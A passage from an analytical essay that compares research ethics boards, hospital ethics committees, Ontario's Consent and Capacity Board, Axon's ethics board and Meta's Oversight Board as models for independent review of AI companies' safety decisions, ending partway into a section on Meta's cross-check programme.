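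The English committees weren't reviewing their employer's products, so the kind of conflict of interest an AI company's staff have can't explain their disagreements. Removing that conflict would therefore not be enough to make a single ruling reliable. When reviewers disagree, anyone who can choose among them also has an advantage. Six of the 15 committees rejected the herbal medicine study, so a researcher who picked one at random would have had a 60% chance of avoiding rejection. With up to three independent random picks, the chance of avoiding rejection at least once would be 94%.

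### Boards that charge for review

American companies that run trials outside universities can often choose which board reviews them. GAO calls a board independent if it isn't part of an organisation that conducts or sponsors research, and many independent boards are businesses. In 2021 they made up 2% of boards but reviewed 48% of research on investigational drugs, up from 25% in 2012, although pandemic restrictions on universities may have inflated the 2021 figure. Two firms backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the independent boards' share of this research.

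In *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* (2006), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel defended for-profit boards against Trudo Lemmens and Carl Elliott. He argued that profit status is a tax category, not a measure of quality. University boards have conflicts too, since their members judge colleagues and their institutions want the money, prestige and new drugs that trials bring. Many academics see board service as an unpaid burden, which doesn't encourage careful work. He also noted that federal regulators had suspended research at Johns Hopkins, Duke and other major universities, and that four of the first eight organisations to win full accreditation were for-profit boards.

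Lemmens and Elliott replied that the companies under review pay all of a commercial board's income and can take their business elsewhere if it is too strict. A delay in approval costs a drug company sales, so boards advertise their speed. Lemmens and Elliott gave examples of much closer ties, including a board whose owner was married to a vice president of the company running the trials. Emanuel dismissed these as anecdotes. Both sides agreed that nobody had good data comparing the quality of the two kinds of board.

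Some of Emanuel's evidence turned out to be wrong. In letters that the same journal published under the title *Research Ethics Boards* (2006), Shamoo and Woeckner disputed Emanuel's claim that the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) had called on a commercial board to re-review studies at suspended universities. The office's director told them that it had never done so. Emanuel had also written that the office had never suspended a for-profit board, but they pointed out that it regulates institutions, not boards. GAO later reported that the office's authority over independent boards had been unclear until 2018. Because the office had hardly examined these boards, their clean record is poor evidence of their quality.

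The commercial boards' best defence is to separate the business from the reviewing. Lestou, Ondrusek and Blajchman, who sat on a Canadian for-profit board, explained that its owners and managers had no vote and that its members earned a fee but no share of the profits. Several American firms have similar barriers. Lemmens and Elliott answered that the firm still depends on clients who can go to another board. Separation reduces the pressure on each vote, but it can't stop clients from leaving a firm whose honest reviewers often reject studies. Over time, lenient firms could win most of the business even if no one pressured a reviewer.

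The Swiss canton of Basel gave each board exclusive jurisdiction so that applicants could no longer pick the most lenient one, and Switzerland's highest court upheld the change. Such a rule may make review slower. Two independent boards told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards at research institutions took about 18 weeks.

An AI company's internal reviewers resemble a university board, and an external evaluator hired by the company resembles a commercial one. The evidence on review boards doesn't show which kind is more trustworthy. Finding out would take an experiment like the one economists ran in Gujarat, India, which randomly changed how pollution auditors got their work and their pay.

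### Who checks the boards

Federal inspections are too rare and too focused on paperwork to settle the matter. From 2010 to 2021 the FDA completed an average of 133 a year, reading up to three protocols each time. It found violations serious enough for official action in 4% of them, most often poor minutes or missing written procedures. The rate was 7% for independent boards. OHRP inspects more thoroughly, reading 30 to 50 studies and watching the board meet. It found at least one broken rule in 52% of its routine inspections, but it completed only 29 of these in 12 years, and none involved an independent board.

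GAO found that neither the FDA nor OHRP had measured whether boards protect people. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* explains that this is hard to measure because almost every study is reviewed, so researchers have no unreviewed group for comparison. The agencies have since held meetings about possible measures but have not adopted any. GAO reported that by December 2025 the FDA was planning to inspect independent boards at least once every five years, while OHRP said that staff cuts were slowing its reforms.

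After half a century, nobody can say how much research review boards reduce harm. They may still be effective, since a board can improve a consent form or talk a researcher out of a reckless dose without the effect showing up in statistics. But because their effectiveness is unproven, a technology company can't gain credibility simply by saying that it has "something like an IRB".

### Who can appeal

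When an American board rejects a study, it must give the researcher written reasons and a chance to respond, but the response goes to the same board. Federal rules don't require an appeal to anyone else, and the institution's officials can't overturn the rejection.

Other countries give researchers more recourse. Canada's national policy on research ethics requires institutions to provide an appeal committee, and bars board members from hearing appeals against their own decisions. In the United Kingdom, a researcher who gets an unfavourable opinion can ask for a different committee to consider the same application. According to *Research ethics committees in the regulation of clinical research*, researchers in Finland could only ask their committee to consult the central one for a second opinion, and had no appeal if the central committee had made the original decision.

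There are few published figures on how often appeals succeed, but the mystery shopper study shows the value of a reply. Ten of its 12 committees asked the researchers for a written response before deciding, and eight of those ten then approved the trial. In most cases the researchers changed some wording about the benefits of taking part in research and defended the opt-out consent. Google, by contrast, did not change its decision after Gebru replied in writing.

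Only the researcher can bring these appeals. A volunteer who thinks a board was wrong to approve a study can complain to the institution or a regulator, but has no matching right to have a second committee review the approval. Sponsors may also have informal ways to appeal. Lemmens and Elliott cite a report in *Bloomberg Markets* that a large commercial board reviewing research for Johns Hopkins reversed a decision under pressure from a sponsor, through a panel made up mostly of substitute members. An AI company should therefore decide who may appeal before it decides how, because if only product teams can challenge a ruling, appeals just give the company a second chance to get the ruling it wants.

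### Boards judge plans, not disputed facts

An IRB normally hears only from the applicant, so it seldom has to decide which of two people is telling the truth about a past event. A hospital ethics committee, by contrast, may hear from a family and a doctor who disagree about a patient.

Boards have sometimes struggled when a factual dispute reached them. According to Medical Device Daily, Congressman Bart Stupak said that Copernicus, a commercial board, had let a study of the antibiotic Ketek continue without examining reports of fraud it had received. This was a politician's account of a board he was investigating, but an AI company's reviewers face a similar complaint when an employee says that someone has falsified a safety test. The board couldn't have resolved the fraud reports by rereading the study's protocol.

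Disputes about a review board's own approval usually go to someone outside the board. Between 2004 and 2009, 22 American sites tested higher and lower oxygen levels in premature babies. The lower level reduced cases of an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more babies died. In 2011 the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) began investigating the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, and two years later it ruled that the consent forms had left out reasonably foreseeable risks. It then suspended enforcement while it worked out what "reasonably foreseeable" meant, and the Government Accountability Office found that the guidance was still unfinished in January 2023. Even with the power to punish, OHRP found it hard to judge a past approval by a standard that nobody had defined beforehand.

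### Facebook's experiment on its users

Federal rules mostly cover federally funded research and regulated products, so much of what technology companies do to their users falls outside them. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds, showing some fewer of their friends' posts with positive words and others fewer with negative words. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported that people who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The effect was tiny, at about one emotional word in a thousand, but many users were angry that Facebook had tried to alter their moods without asking.

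Facebook held that users had consented by accepting its data policy. Forbes reported that the company had added the word "research" to that policy four months after the experiment. The review board at Cornell, where Jeffrey Hancock was a professor, decided it didn't need to review the study because Facebook had collected the data and the Cornell researchers had worked only with the results. The journal that published the paper later issued an expression of concern about consent, but acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the federal rules.

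In October 2014 Facebook announced its own research review process. Research would need extra review before it began if it studied particular groups, such as people of a certain age, or deeply personal matters, such as emotions, or if it involved work with academics. The review panel consisted of senior researchers and staff from the engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams. *Evolving the IRB* (Jackman and Kanerva, 2016), written by two Facebook employees, describes how the process worked. Researchers had training in ethics and privacy, and a manager screened each proposal. Harder cases went to the review group, which weighed the benefits of the research against its possible harms and considered whether the research fitted what people expected of Facebook.

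Facebook's review process was better than having no formal review, and publishing the criteria allowed critics to challenge them. But it lacked several of the features that give a federal board its limited independence. The panel Facebook announced had no seat for an outsider, no inspector could read its minutes, and no public rule stopped executives from overruling it. The panel was also set up to approve future research, so someone who believed that the 2012 experiment had harmed a depressed user could still take the claim only to Facebook.

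In *Misjudgements will drive social trials underground* (2014), the bioethicist Michelle Meyer warned that companies would respond to the outrage over Facebook's 2012 experiment by continuing to experiment on their users and keeping the results secret. Outsiders had learned about that experiment only because Facebook let its researchers publish it.

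## Hospital ethics committees: deciding disputes to which the hospital is a party

Most American hospitals have an ethics committee that advises doctors, patients and families on hard decisions about care, teaches staff and helps write hospital policy. *Legal Briefing* (Pope, 2011) traces these committees partly to the panels that chose which patients would get dialysis in the 1960s. In 1976 New Jersey's highest court encouraged their use in the case of Karen Quinlan, a comatose young woman on a ventilator, by suggesting that ethics committees could do reviews that would otherwise fall to courts.

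Hospitals don't often call on their ethics committees. Ellen Fox and colleagues surveyed American general hospitals around 2000 and found that 81% had an ethics consultation service, but the median service had handled only three cases in the previous year. In their follow-up survey, published in 2022, the median was still three, and the share of hospitals that formally evaluated their service had fallen from 28% to 19%.

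There is good evidence that the advice helps. In 2003 Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published a randomised trial in seven hospitals, covering 551 intensive-care patients whose treatment had led to a conflict over values. The researchers offered an ethics consultation in about half the cases. Death rates were similar in the two groups. Among patients who died in hospital, those in the consultation group spent about three fewer days there and 1.7 fewer days on a ventilator. Of the doctors, nurses and patients or relatives who gave an opinion, 87% found the consultations helpful. The trial didn't measure whether the decisions were right, and the consultants had no power to impose them, so it is weak evidence of how well they would do as judges.

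The law professor Thaddeus Pope argues in *The Growing Power of Healthcare Ethics Committees Heightens Due Process Concerns* (2014) that ethics committees have moved from mediating disputes to deciding them, without changing their structure to suit the new role. The clearest case is Texas, where a committee's ruling can let a hospital end life-sustaining treatment against a family's wishes.

### The Texas procedure

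The Texas Advance Directives Act of 1999 deals with what doctors call futility disputes. In a typical dispute, a patient in intensive care can no longer make decisions, the family wants treatment to continue, and the doctors think it can do no more good. According to *Medical futility in Texas* (Mayo, 2014), Texas is the only American state that combines a time limit, compulsory review by an ethics committee and, at the end, probable legal immunity for the doctors and the hospital.

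*Texas Advance Directives Act* (Pope, 2016) describes the procedure that follows when the attending physician, the doctor in charge of the patient, refuses to carry out the family's decision. An ethics or medical committee must review the refusal, and treatment continues in the meantime. The Act bars the attending physician from sitting on the committee but sets no other rule about its membership. A research review board, by contrast, must have one member from outside the institution.

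The hospital tells the family about the meeting and gives them a statement of their rights and a state list of contacts who might help with a transfer. In September 2015 the list named three healthcare providers, four law firms and two advocacy groups. At the meeting the doctors usually speak first and the family replies. The committee then deliberates in private and explains its decision in writing.

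If the committee agrees with the family, the doctor must make a reasonable effort to transfer the patient to a doctor who will provide the treatment. If it agrees with the doctor, staff must still help look for a transfer, but a waiting period begins. When that period ends, the hospital may stop the treatment, though not pain relief. Anyone who follows the procedure is immune from civil and criminal liability and from discipline by a licensing board.

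A court can extend the waiting period only if the evidence supports a reasonable expectation that a willing doctor or hospital will be found with more time. On the usual reading of the Act, the court can't consider whether the committee was right. Pope cites a 2005 case in which the family's medical evidence counted as "irrelevant" because the committee had already ruled.

Texas amended the procedure after eight months of talks between hospitals, doctors, clergy and right-to-life groups, and the changes took effect in September 2023, according to the Texas Hospital Association's *End-of-Life Care in Texas Hospitals*. The new terms are in the Texas Health and Safety Code's *Procedure if Not Effectuating Directive or Treatment Decision for Certain Patients* (2023).

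| Step | Before September 2023 | Since September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients covered | Could include patients able to speak for themselves | Only patients who lack capacity or cannot communicate |
| Notice of the meeting | 48 hours | 7 calendar days |
| Family's part in the meeting | May attend | May attend, argue and respond, with close relatives and up to four others, such as a lawyer or a doctor |
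| Medical records | At most the last 30 days | The whole current stay |
| Test for the committee | "Medically inappropriate", with no definition | Five listed considerations, and no judgments about quality of life |
| Waiting period | 10 days | 25 days |
| Court's role | May extend the wait if a transfer is a reasonable prospect | The same |

The search for a transfer now starts when the family gets notice of the meeting, not after the ruling. If a breathing tube through the neck or a feeding tube into the stomach would make another hospital more willing to take the patient, the doctors must generally perform that operation, and the 25 days don't start until they have.

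These changes improve the hearing, but the hospital still chooses the committee, and the family cannot appeal the committee's decision on whether treatment should stop.

### Tinslee Lewis

The best-documented dispute under the old rules concerned Tinslee Lewis, who was born prematurely in February 2019 with a severe heart defect and underdeveloped lungs. Doctors at Cook Children's Medical Center in Fort Worth operated on her several times. After a crisis that July, she needed constant ventilation, and the doctors kept her deeply sedated. They came to regard her case as hopeless and further treatment as cruel. Her mother, who had a strong religious faith, did not accept that Tinslee was suffering in the way the staff described, and believed there was a solution the doctors weren't seeing. Hospitals in Boston and Houston reviewed her records, agreed that more surgery would not help, and declined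 to take her.

In late September the attending physician asked the ethics committee to step in. Birdwell's majority opinion for the appeal court, *T.L. v. Cook Children's Medical Center*, describes what followed. On Friday 25 October the committee's chair sent the mother formal notice of a meeting the following Wednesday. The chair later testified that nobody had told the mother before then that the committee would make the final decision. Twenty-two of its 25 members attended, 19 of them hospital employees, and nobody made a transcript. They heard from the attending physician, the mother and the mother's father for two hours, then deliberated for 30 to 45 minutes and unanimously backed the doctors.

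The mother sued on the last day of the waiting period. The trial court refused to order the hospital to continue treatment, but in July 2020 the appeal court reversed that decision and granted her an injunction until a full trial.

Her first obstacle was that the constitutional right to due process protects people against the state, and Cook Children's is a private hospital. The majority reasoned that Texas had given the hospital the government's power to override a parent's decision about a child and its power to decide what counts as a lawful way of dying. Dissenting in *T.L. v. Cook Children's Medical Center*, Gabriel (2020) denied that the hospital's decision was state action.

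The majority then compared the mother's hearing with the one a doctor would get if the hospital proposed to discipline him. The doctor would have at least 30 days' notice, a list of witnesses, a lawyer, a record of the hearing and the right to cross-examine. The mother had two full business days and part of a third to prepare. She had no guaranteed chance to present a medical opinion that contradicted the doctors', and the chair admitted that the committee's practice was not to let a family's medical expert attend. The court thought she needed a real chance to get a second opinion, and noted that new patients in Dallas or Houston waited an average of 12 days or more to see a cardiologist.

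It also objected to the words "medically inappropriate", which the Act did not define. When asked what standard of proof the committee had used, the chair said that it considered burdens and benefits for the patient. Without a standard to check a ruling against, nobody can show that it is mistaken. Google's finding that LaMDA was not sentient also lacked such a standard.

The mother had complained that hospital employees dominated the committee, but the court based its ruling on the poor notice, the inadequate hearing and the missing standard. Those faults were easy to prove from letters and testimony, while it would have been much harder to prove that 19 employees voted as they did because the hospital paid them.

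Cook Children's Medical Center (2020) asked the U.S. Supreme Court to intervene, describing the matter in its petition as internal review of private medical care in a private facility. The Court refused in January 2021, and the case went back to the lower court, as WORLD's *Life for Tinslee Lewis* reported. The Act remained in force because the appeal court had ruled only on how the procedure applied to this family.

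On 7 April 2022 Tinslee went home, aged three, with a portable ventilator and round-the-clock nursing. FOX 4's *Tinslee Lewis, at center of life support battle, leaves Fort Worth hospital* reports that Texas Right to Life, a group that had campaigned for her, said a tracheotomy had improved her health. The attending physician was wrong when he testified that she would probably not live another six months even with treatment. But the committee had also decided that treatment was hurting her more than it helped, and her survival doesn't show whether that was true at the time.

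If the hospital had switched off the ventilator in November 2019, she would have died and the doctor's forecast would have looked correct. A committee that rules in favor of withdrawing life support rarely finds out whether it was wrong, so it can work for years without learning its error rate. An AI company that wrongly declares a model safe and releases it is more likely to discover the mistake, though its users bear the harm.

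### How often committees agree with doctors

Martin Smith and colleagues surveyed Texas hospitals about the Act's first five years and counted 256 reviews. The committees agreed with the doctors in about 70% of them. Pope also reports that the committee at Memorial Hermann, a large Houston hospital, agreed with the doctor in 30 of 34 cases between 2000 and 2013.

These rates could come from a fair committee as well as a biased one. Doctors choose which cases to refer, and few disputes reach a committee. Pope estimates that talks and mediation resolve more than 95% of futility disputes. In data from 16 large hospitals, staff used the Act's procedure in only 65 of 974 futility cases. If doctors refer a case only when they feel confident in their position, an impartial committee will usually agree with them.

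Suppose, as an invented example, that doctors are right in 90 of every 100 cases they refer. A committee that is always right will agree with them 90 times. A biased committee that backs them in all 90 and in half of the ten cases where they are wrong will agree with them 95 times. Over 34 cases, the first committee would agree about 31 times on average and the second about 32, so Memorial Hermann's 30 agreements could have come from either. Yet the biased committee rules against half of the families who are in the right. A low rate of agreement wouldn't prove fairness either, because the doctors might be referring weak cases.

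An outsider would learn more if independent doctors read the same files without knowing the result. Comparing rulings on similar patients with and without insurance would also help. Pope cites a study in which doctors were more likely to see treatment as futile when the patient was uninsured, but it examined doctors' perceptions, not committees' rulings.

The Act uses the search for a transfer as a substitute for an outside opinion. If no other hospital will take the patient, that is supposed to confirm the committee's decision. Pope points out that few hospitals will accept a patient after another hospital's committee has called the treatment inappropriate, so a refusal may just reflect the first ruling. A hospital may also refuse because it has no free bed or doesn't want the cost. The refusals from Boston and Houston in the Lewis case were better evidence than most, because both came before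 the committee met. But the doctors there were deciding whether they had anything to offer Tinslee, not whether her mother was wrong to want the ventilator kept on.

For its first 24 years the Act didn't require hospitals to report how they used it. The 2023 amendments do, but hospitals have 180 days from notifying the family to file a report, so none was due until late February 2024. Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025) records that the state received no reports between September and December 2023, but committees may still have met in those months.

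### The case against the committees

Robert Truog, a Harvard professor of medical ethics and an intensive-care doctor, is one of the Act's most persistent critics. Pope quotes him describing committee members as "unavoidably 'insiders'". Most are doctors, nurses and other clinicians from the same hospital, and Truog worries that they will give too little weight to families whose beliefs or values are unpopular. His concern would apply even if no member cared about the hospital's finances. Whether a few more weeks on a ventilator are worth having depends partly on values, and clinicians may judge this differently from the community the hospital serves.

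Pope puts more stress on money. The hospital that pays the committee's members, or gives them the right to practise there, may be losing money on the patient whose treatment they are reviewing, and may also face a lawsuit. Kalilah Roberson-Reese had a caesarean section at Memorial Hermann and ended up on a ventilator after amniotic fluid leaked into her lungs. Her breathing tube later fell out, and 20 minutes without oxygen left her with serious brain damage. Within days the hospital began the Act's procedure. Her public health insurance had run out, and Texas Right to Life suggested in a court petition that the hospital was trying to "bury mistakes".

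That was an allegation by one side in a lawsuit, and the hospital's doctors may have had sound medical reasons. But even without bad faith, the hospital had a conflict of interest, because the patient's survival could increase what it owed in damages. Nothing in the Act would have stopped it from ruling on the case. Keeping the attending physician off the committee doesn't remove that conflict, since the hospital itself would owe the damages. The conflict rule for research review boards has the same gap.

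### The case for them

Robert Fine, a doctor at Baylor University Medical Center in Dallas, helped create the Act and has defended it since. *Resolution of futility by due process* (Fine and Mayo, 2003) presents the Act as a form of due process outside the courts, for a problem that no earlier law had dealt with effectively. Going to court is slow, expensive and public. Pope acknowledges that without legal protection, doctors tend to give in to families even when they believe the treatment is cruel, and the patient has to endure it.

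Baylor's early results were reassuring. In the first 16 months under the Act, the hospital had 36 futility cases, and in 29 of them the family promptly agreed to withdraw treatment. Only five cases went through the formal procedure. In three of these the family agreed after receiving the committee's report, and in the other two the patient died during the waiting period, so the hospital didn't end treatment over a family's continuing objection in any of the five.

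Texas hospitals have also often chosen not to use the power they won. Among patients in Smith's survey who were still alive when the ten days ran out, hospitals stopped treatment for 33 and continued it for 45 despite the committees' rulings. Pope estimates from a later survey that hospitals statewide stop treatment under the Act about five times a year, although he doubts that the hospitals that replied were typical. Kapottos and Youngner, in *The Texas Advanced Directive Law*, have their own criticisms of the law but think it seems to work constructively in the cases that reach review.

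It is harder to say why so many families gave way. Fine has written that some are relieved when a committee makes the decision for them. Mayo has suggested that others see the outcome as already decided. Pope calls this a "shadow effect", in which a family that knows the hospital can win may agree without a hearing. Both cases appear in the figures as agreements, so a high settlement rate can't show that the families were persuaded.

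Fine's defence is strongest on the need for a procedure quicker than a lawsuit, but it gives outsiders much less reason to think the committees' rulings are correct. Pope agrees that such a procedure is needed and calls the Act a commendable attempt to balance speed against fairness, but concludes that it is "far more efficient than it is fair." According to Pope, the Act's main authors, who are among its defenders, acknowledged weaknesses in it years before the 2023 amendments.

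### Borrowing judges from other hospitals

*Multi-Institutional Healthcare Ethics Committees* (Pope, 2009) proposes committees drawn from several hospitals, so that no hospital's committee would control the decision in that hospital's dispute. This would weaken the conflict of interest while keeping the expertise, because the members would still understand intensive care. They could also still meet without a court's formalities, and they would bring a wider range of views and share their resources.

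A shared committee would also get more practice. The chair at Cook Children's said that doctors there invoked the Texas procedure "maybe once a year". If ten hospitals each had one dispute a year, the committee would hear ten, enough to build a record of rulings and notice when a new ruling is inconsistent with earlier ones.

The proposal addresses Pope's worry about money better than Truog's about values. Doctors from another hospital have no financial stake in the patient's treatment, but they have had similar training and may share the treating doctors' view of what makes treatment worthwhile. They may also be lenient towards a neighbouring hospital whose staff will one day judge a dispute of theirs. A panel of engineers from rival AI companies would be tempted to be lenient for the same reason, or to be harsh in order to damage a competitor.

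Pope's 2016 article also discusses some smaller changes. A hospital could reserve a quarter of the committee's seats for people who don't work there, or give seats to groups that represent disabled and older people. For appeals, he suggests copying how American courts review hospitals' decisions to discipline doctors. The judge checks whether the hospital followed a fair procedure and whether substantial evidence supports its finding, but doesn't decide the medical question again. This would be much cheaper than a new trial, and it would give the committee a reason to keep the kind of record that Cook Children's lacked.

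### Ontario's outside tribunal

The Canadian province of Ontario sends these disputes to the Consent and Capacity Board, a tribunal whose members the provincial government appoints. A panel usually includes a lawyer, a doctor and a member of the public. The losing side can appeal to a court on the facts as well as the law.

In *Cuthbertson v. Rasouli* (2013), two Toronto doctors argued that they could bypass the board because they needed nobody's consent to withdraw treatment that had no medical benefit. Their patient, Hassan Rasouli, had suffered severe brain damage from an infection after surgery. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled against the doctors by five votes to two. It held that Ontario law required the consent of Rasouli's wife, who made decisions for him, and that doctors who thought she was deciding wrongly had to go to the board. During the litigation, doctors changed his diagnosis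 from a vegetative state to a minimally conscious one.

The board also decides a different question from a Texas committee, namely whether the relative has followed Ontario's legal rules for making the patient's treatment decisions. The relative must follow any applicable wishes the patient expressed while capable. If there are none, the relative must act in the patient's best interests, which include the patient's values and beliefs as well as the likely effect of treatment. If the relative hasn't followed these rules, the board can order them to comply by a deadline, and a relative who doesn't comply loses the authority to decide. Both sides therefore know in advance what they have to prove, and medical opinion is only part of the evidence.

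An outside tribunal can decide quickly. The Ontario board must begin its hearing within seven days of an application and rule within a day of the hearing's end. Those seven days are no longer than the notice a Texas hospital must now give before its committee meets. Appeals take much longer, and treatment normally continues until they are over, so a patient may spend months on a ventilator that the doctors, and perhaps the board, believe is doing harm. But in Ontario the doctor must apply to the board and prove the case for stopping treatment. A Texas family that loses before the committee has 25 days to find another hospital, and under the Act it can ask a judge only for more time.

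## Outside boards created by the company: Axon and Meta

Ontario's government appoints the people who judge disputes between doctors and patients' families. Some technology companies have tried an arrangement between that and internal review, in which the reviewers work elsewhere but the company decides how to choose and pay them and what they may rule on. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up a board that could only give advice. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up a board that can overrule the company on individual posts.

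Google announced an eight-member outside council in 2019 and planned for it to meet four times a year. It dissolved the council about a week later, after its own staff petitioned over the choice of two members, as Schuett and colleagues recount.

### Axon's board and the Taser drone

Axon created its AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board in 2018 to advise it on new products for the police. The company's directors appointed the first members. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended, and the board held two official meetings a year. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, supplied staff, did research and drafted the board's reports.

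In its first report, in June 2019, the board advised Axon not to put face recognition on body cameras. Its members thought the technology wasn't accurate enough, especially since its accuracy varied by race and gender. Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being. This was a real success for the board, but Axon gave up little by agreeing, because it had no such camera on the market. Axon also followed the advice for only a few years after the board ended. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that check faces against a watch list.

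Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, cared much more about drones. Fortune (2022) reported that he had been promoting armed drones in schools since at least 2019, when he described the idea in his book *The End of Killing*. The board spent more than a year on a more limited proposal, a pilot study in which police would use a Taser-equipped drone only where it might prevent a police shooting. In the spring of 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot, according to a statement by former members that AI News quoted.

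A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Smith then announced that Axon would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings. The company would station them in schools and other likely targets, and surround those places with live-streaming cameras. The Markup (2023) found that the board had never considered the drone as a response to mass shootings. Its members "pleaded with the company to pull back" before the announcement, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Smith went ahead because he believed the drone could save lives and wanted the public to debate it.

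Nine members resigned on 6 June 2022. Their reasons appear in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), which says they had joined in the belief that they could influence the company and had, for a time, seen that happen. Axon halted the drone plan. (Schuett and colleagues count 11 members on the board, but an 8–4 vote takes 12.)

Outsiders had good reason to take the 8–4 vote seriously, because Axon had picked and paid the board members and most of them still opposed a project that its chief executive wanted. But the vote covered only a small police pilot, so it didn't settle whether drones would make schools safer. It was also only advice, which Smith could ignore. In the Policing Project's press release *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), the departing members complained that Axon had bypassed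 its commitment to consult them, a commitment they could enforce only by leaving. The resignations came amid wider public criticism, so it's hard to say how much they did to stop the drone.

In late 2022 Axon announced a successor, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, with 11 members in the United States and seven in Britain. According to Schuett and colleagues, the council comments on only some of Axon's products and concentrates on racial equity and ethics, a narrower job than the old board had. The Markup reported that by September 2023 Axon had bought a company that makes military drones.

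### Who pays and picks Meta's board

Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced its Oversight Board in 2018, and the board chose its first cases in October 2020. Meta pays into an irrevocable trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. The board's five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, explains that Meta cannot respond to a decision it dislikes by withdrawing money it has already committed.

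Meta can still decide how much funding to provide next. In 2024 it contributed $30 million to keep the board funded through 2027, and the board made some budget cuts. In May 2026 Meta extended the funding through 2028. The board did not disclose the amount, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026), although MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* puts it at $13 million. A trust like this protects the board from punishment for any one ruling, but much less from a company that gradually loses interest, because the board must keep persuading Meta to renew its funding.

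Meta appoints the trustees, and the trustees appoint the members. A special committee chose the first members. Since then, a committee of the board has proposed new ones, and members of the public may suggest candidates. Members serve three-year terms, which the board can renew twice. They work part-time, reportedly for six-figure pay, and the board had 21 members in late 2025. The trustees can remove members for breaking the code of conduct but not for their decisions in cases. Meta therefore had much influence over the board at the start and has less over who joins it now.

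### How one video reached the board

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a video, apparently AI-generated, in which a Labour councillor in Scotland seemed to say that refugees were welcome even if they raped women. The councillor and another person reported it. Facebook's systems didn't prioritize the reports, so no human reviewed the video. Both people appealed to Meta, but no human reviewed it then either.

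A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals may appeal to the Oversight Board. A committee of the board selects a few cases, and the board asks Meta for its reasons and invites public comments. A panel studies each case and drafts a decision, which a majority of the board must approve.

The other complainant, not the councillor, filed the appeal. When the board contacted Meta, the company decided that the video broke no rule and didn't need an AI label. On 17 September 2026, about ten months after the video went up, the Oversight Board overruled Meta in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026). The majority found that the video was hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of sexual violence. A minority thought the video targeted the politician's supposed opinions, and that political speech deserved more protection.

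Meta must obey the board's decision on whether a post stays up or comes down, and the board says Meta has always kept its promise to do so. Decisions usually also include recommendations about Meta's rules or systems, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days but may decline. *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the same day as the councillor ruling, the board ordered Facebook to remove a deepfake of a Muslim campaigner and made nine recommendations. Meta had to remove the two videos, but it did not have to change its deepfake rules.

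This procedure gives an outsider far more to evaluate than Google's one-line verdict on LaMDA did. The decision describes the video, names the rule, explains how the majority applied it and records the objections. Users could also watch the video, which is the main evidence, for themselves, whereas outsiders can seldom examine the main evidence in a dispute about whether an AI model is dangerous.

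### Appeals, rulings and recommendations

According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report*, which has the latest full-year figures, the board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, up 33% from 2023. That total includes eight cases that Meta referred. The board issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals, so nearly everyone who appealed got no ruling.

Of the 65 decisions, 32 were standard rulings, two were expedited rulings about violence after Venezuela's election, and 31 were summary decisions. The board issues a summary decision when Meta changes its mind about a post after the board has selected the case, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. So in nearly half of the 2024 decisions, Meta missed or ignored its mistake when only the user was complaining, and reversed itself once it knew that the board had selected the case.

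The annual report gives no overall reversal rate. Such a rate wouldn't show how often Meta is wrong about ordinary posts anyway, because the board picks difficult or important cases. The board depends on Meta for money, which gives it a reason to go easy on the company, but it can best prove its usefulness by finding mistakes. A reversal therefore isn't necessarily an admission against the board's own interest, as a ruling against Meta by the company's own staff might be.

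The board's recommendations matter more than its rulings on single posts because they can affect millions of users. In the five-year review, the board said Meta had "implemented 75%" of its more than 300 recommendations, and MediaPost repeated the figure. The breakdown in the annual report is much less favorable to Meta.

| Status in August 2025 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out | 60 |
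| Published information shows that Meta partly carried it out | 47 |
| Meta has reported progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done this or already did, but has published no proof | 47 |
| Meta declined, in some cases after studying feasibility | 46 |
| Meta left it out of its response or reframed it | 26 |

Published evidence shows that Meta fully carried out only 60 of these 315 recommendations (19%), or 34% including those partly completed. Any figure near 75% has to include promises Meta is still carrying out and work it has reported without publishing proof. The board deserves credit for publishing the breakdown and for keeping its own count separate from Meta's. But it has an interest in appearing effective, and its headline figure gives a more favorable picture than its data.

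Some recommendations have had large effects. After the board ruled on an altered video of President Biden, Meta began labelling AI-generated and altered posts in May 2024. Over 29 days that October, users viewed more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. Meta also stopped removing every post that used the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", about people on its list of dangerous individuals, after the board pointed out that the word has many meanings and isn't always praise. The board's data team later found that, among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word had risen by 19.5%.

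### What Meta didn't tell the board about cross-check

Cross-check is a programme that gives posts by prominent users extra review before Facebook removes them. In January 2021 Facebook suspended Donald Trump after the attack on the U.S. Capitol and asked the board to rule on the suspension. It mentioned cross-check only after the board asked whether Trump's account had gone through the ordinary process.

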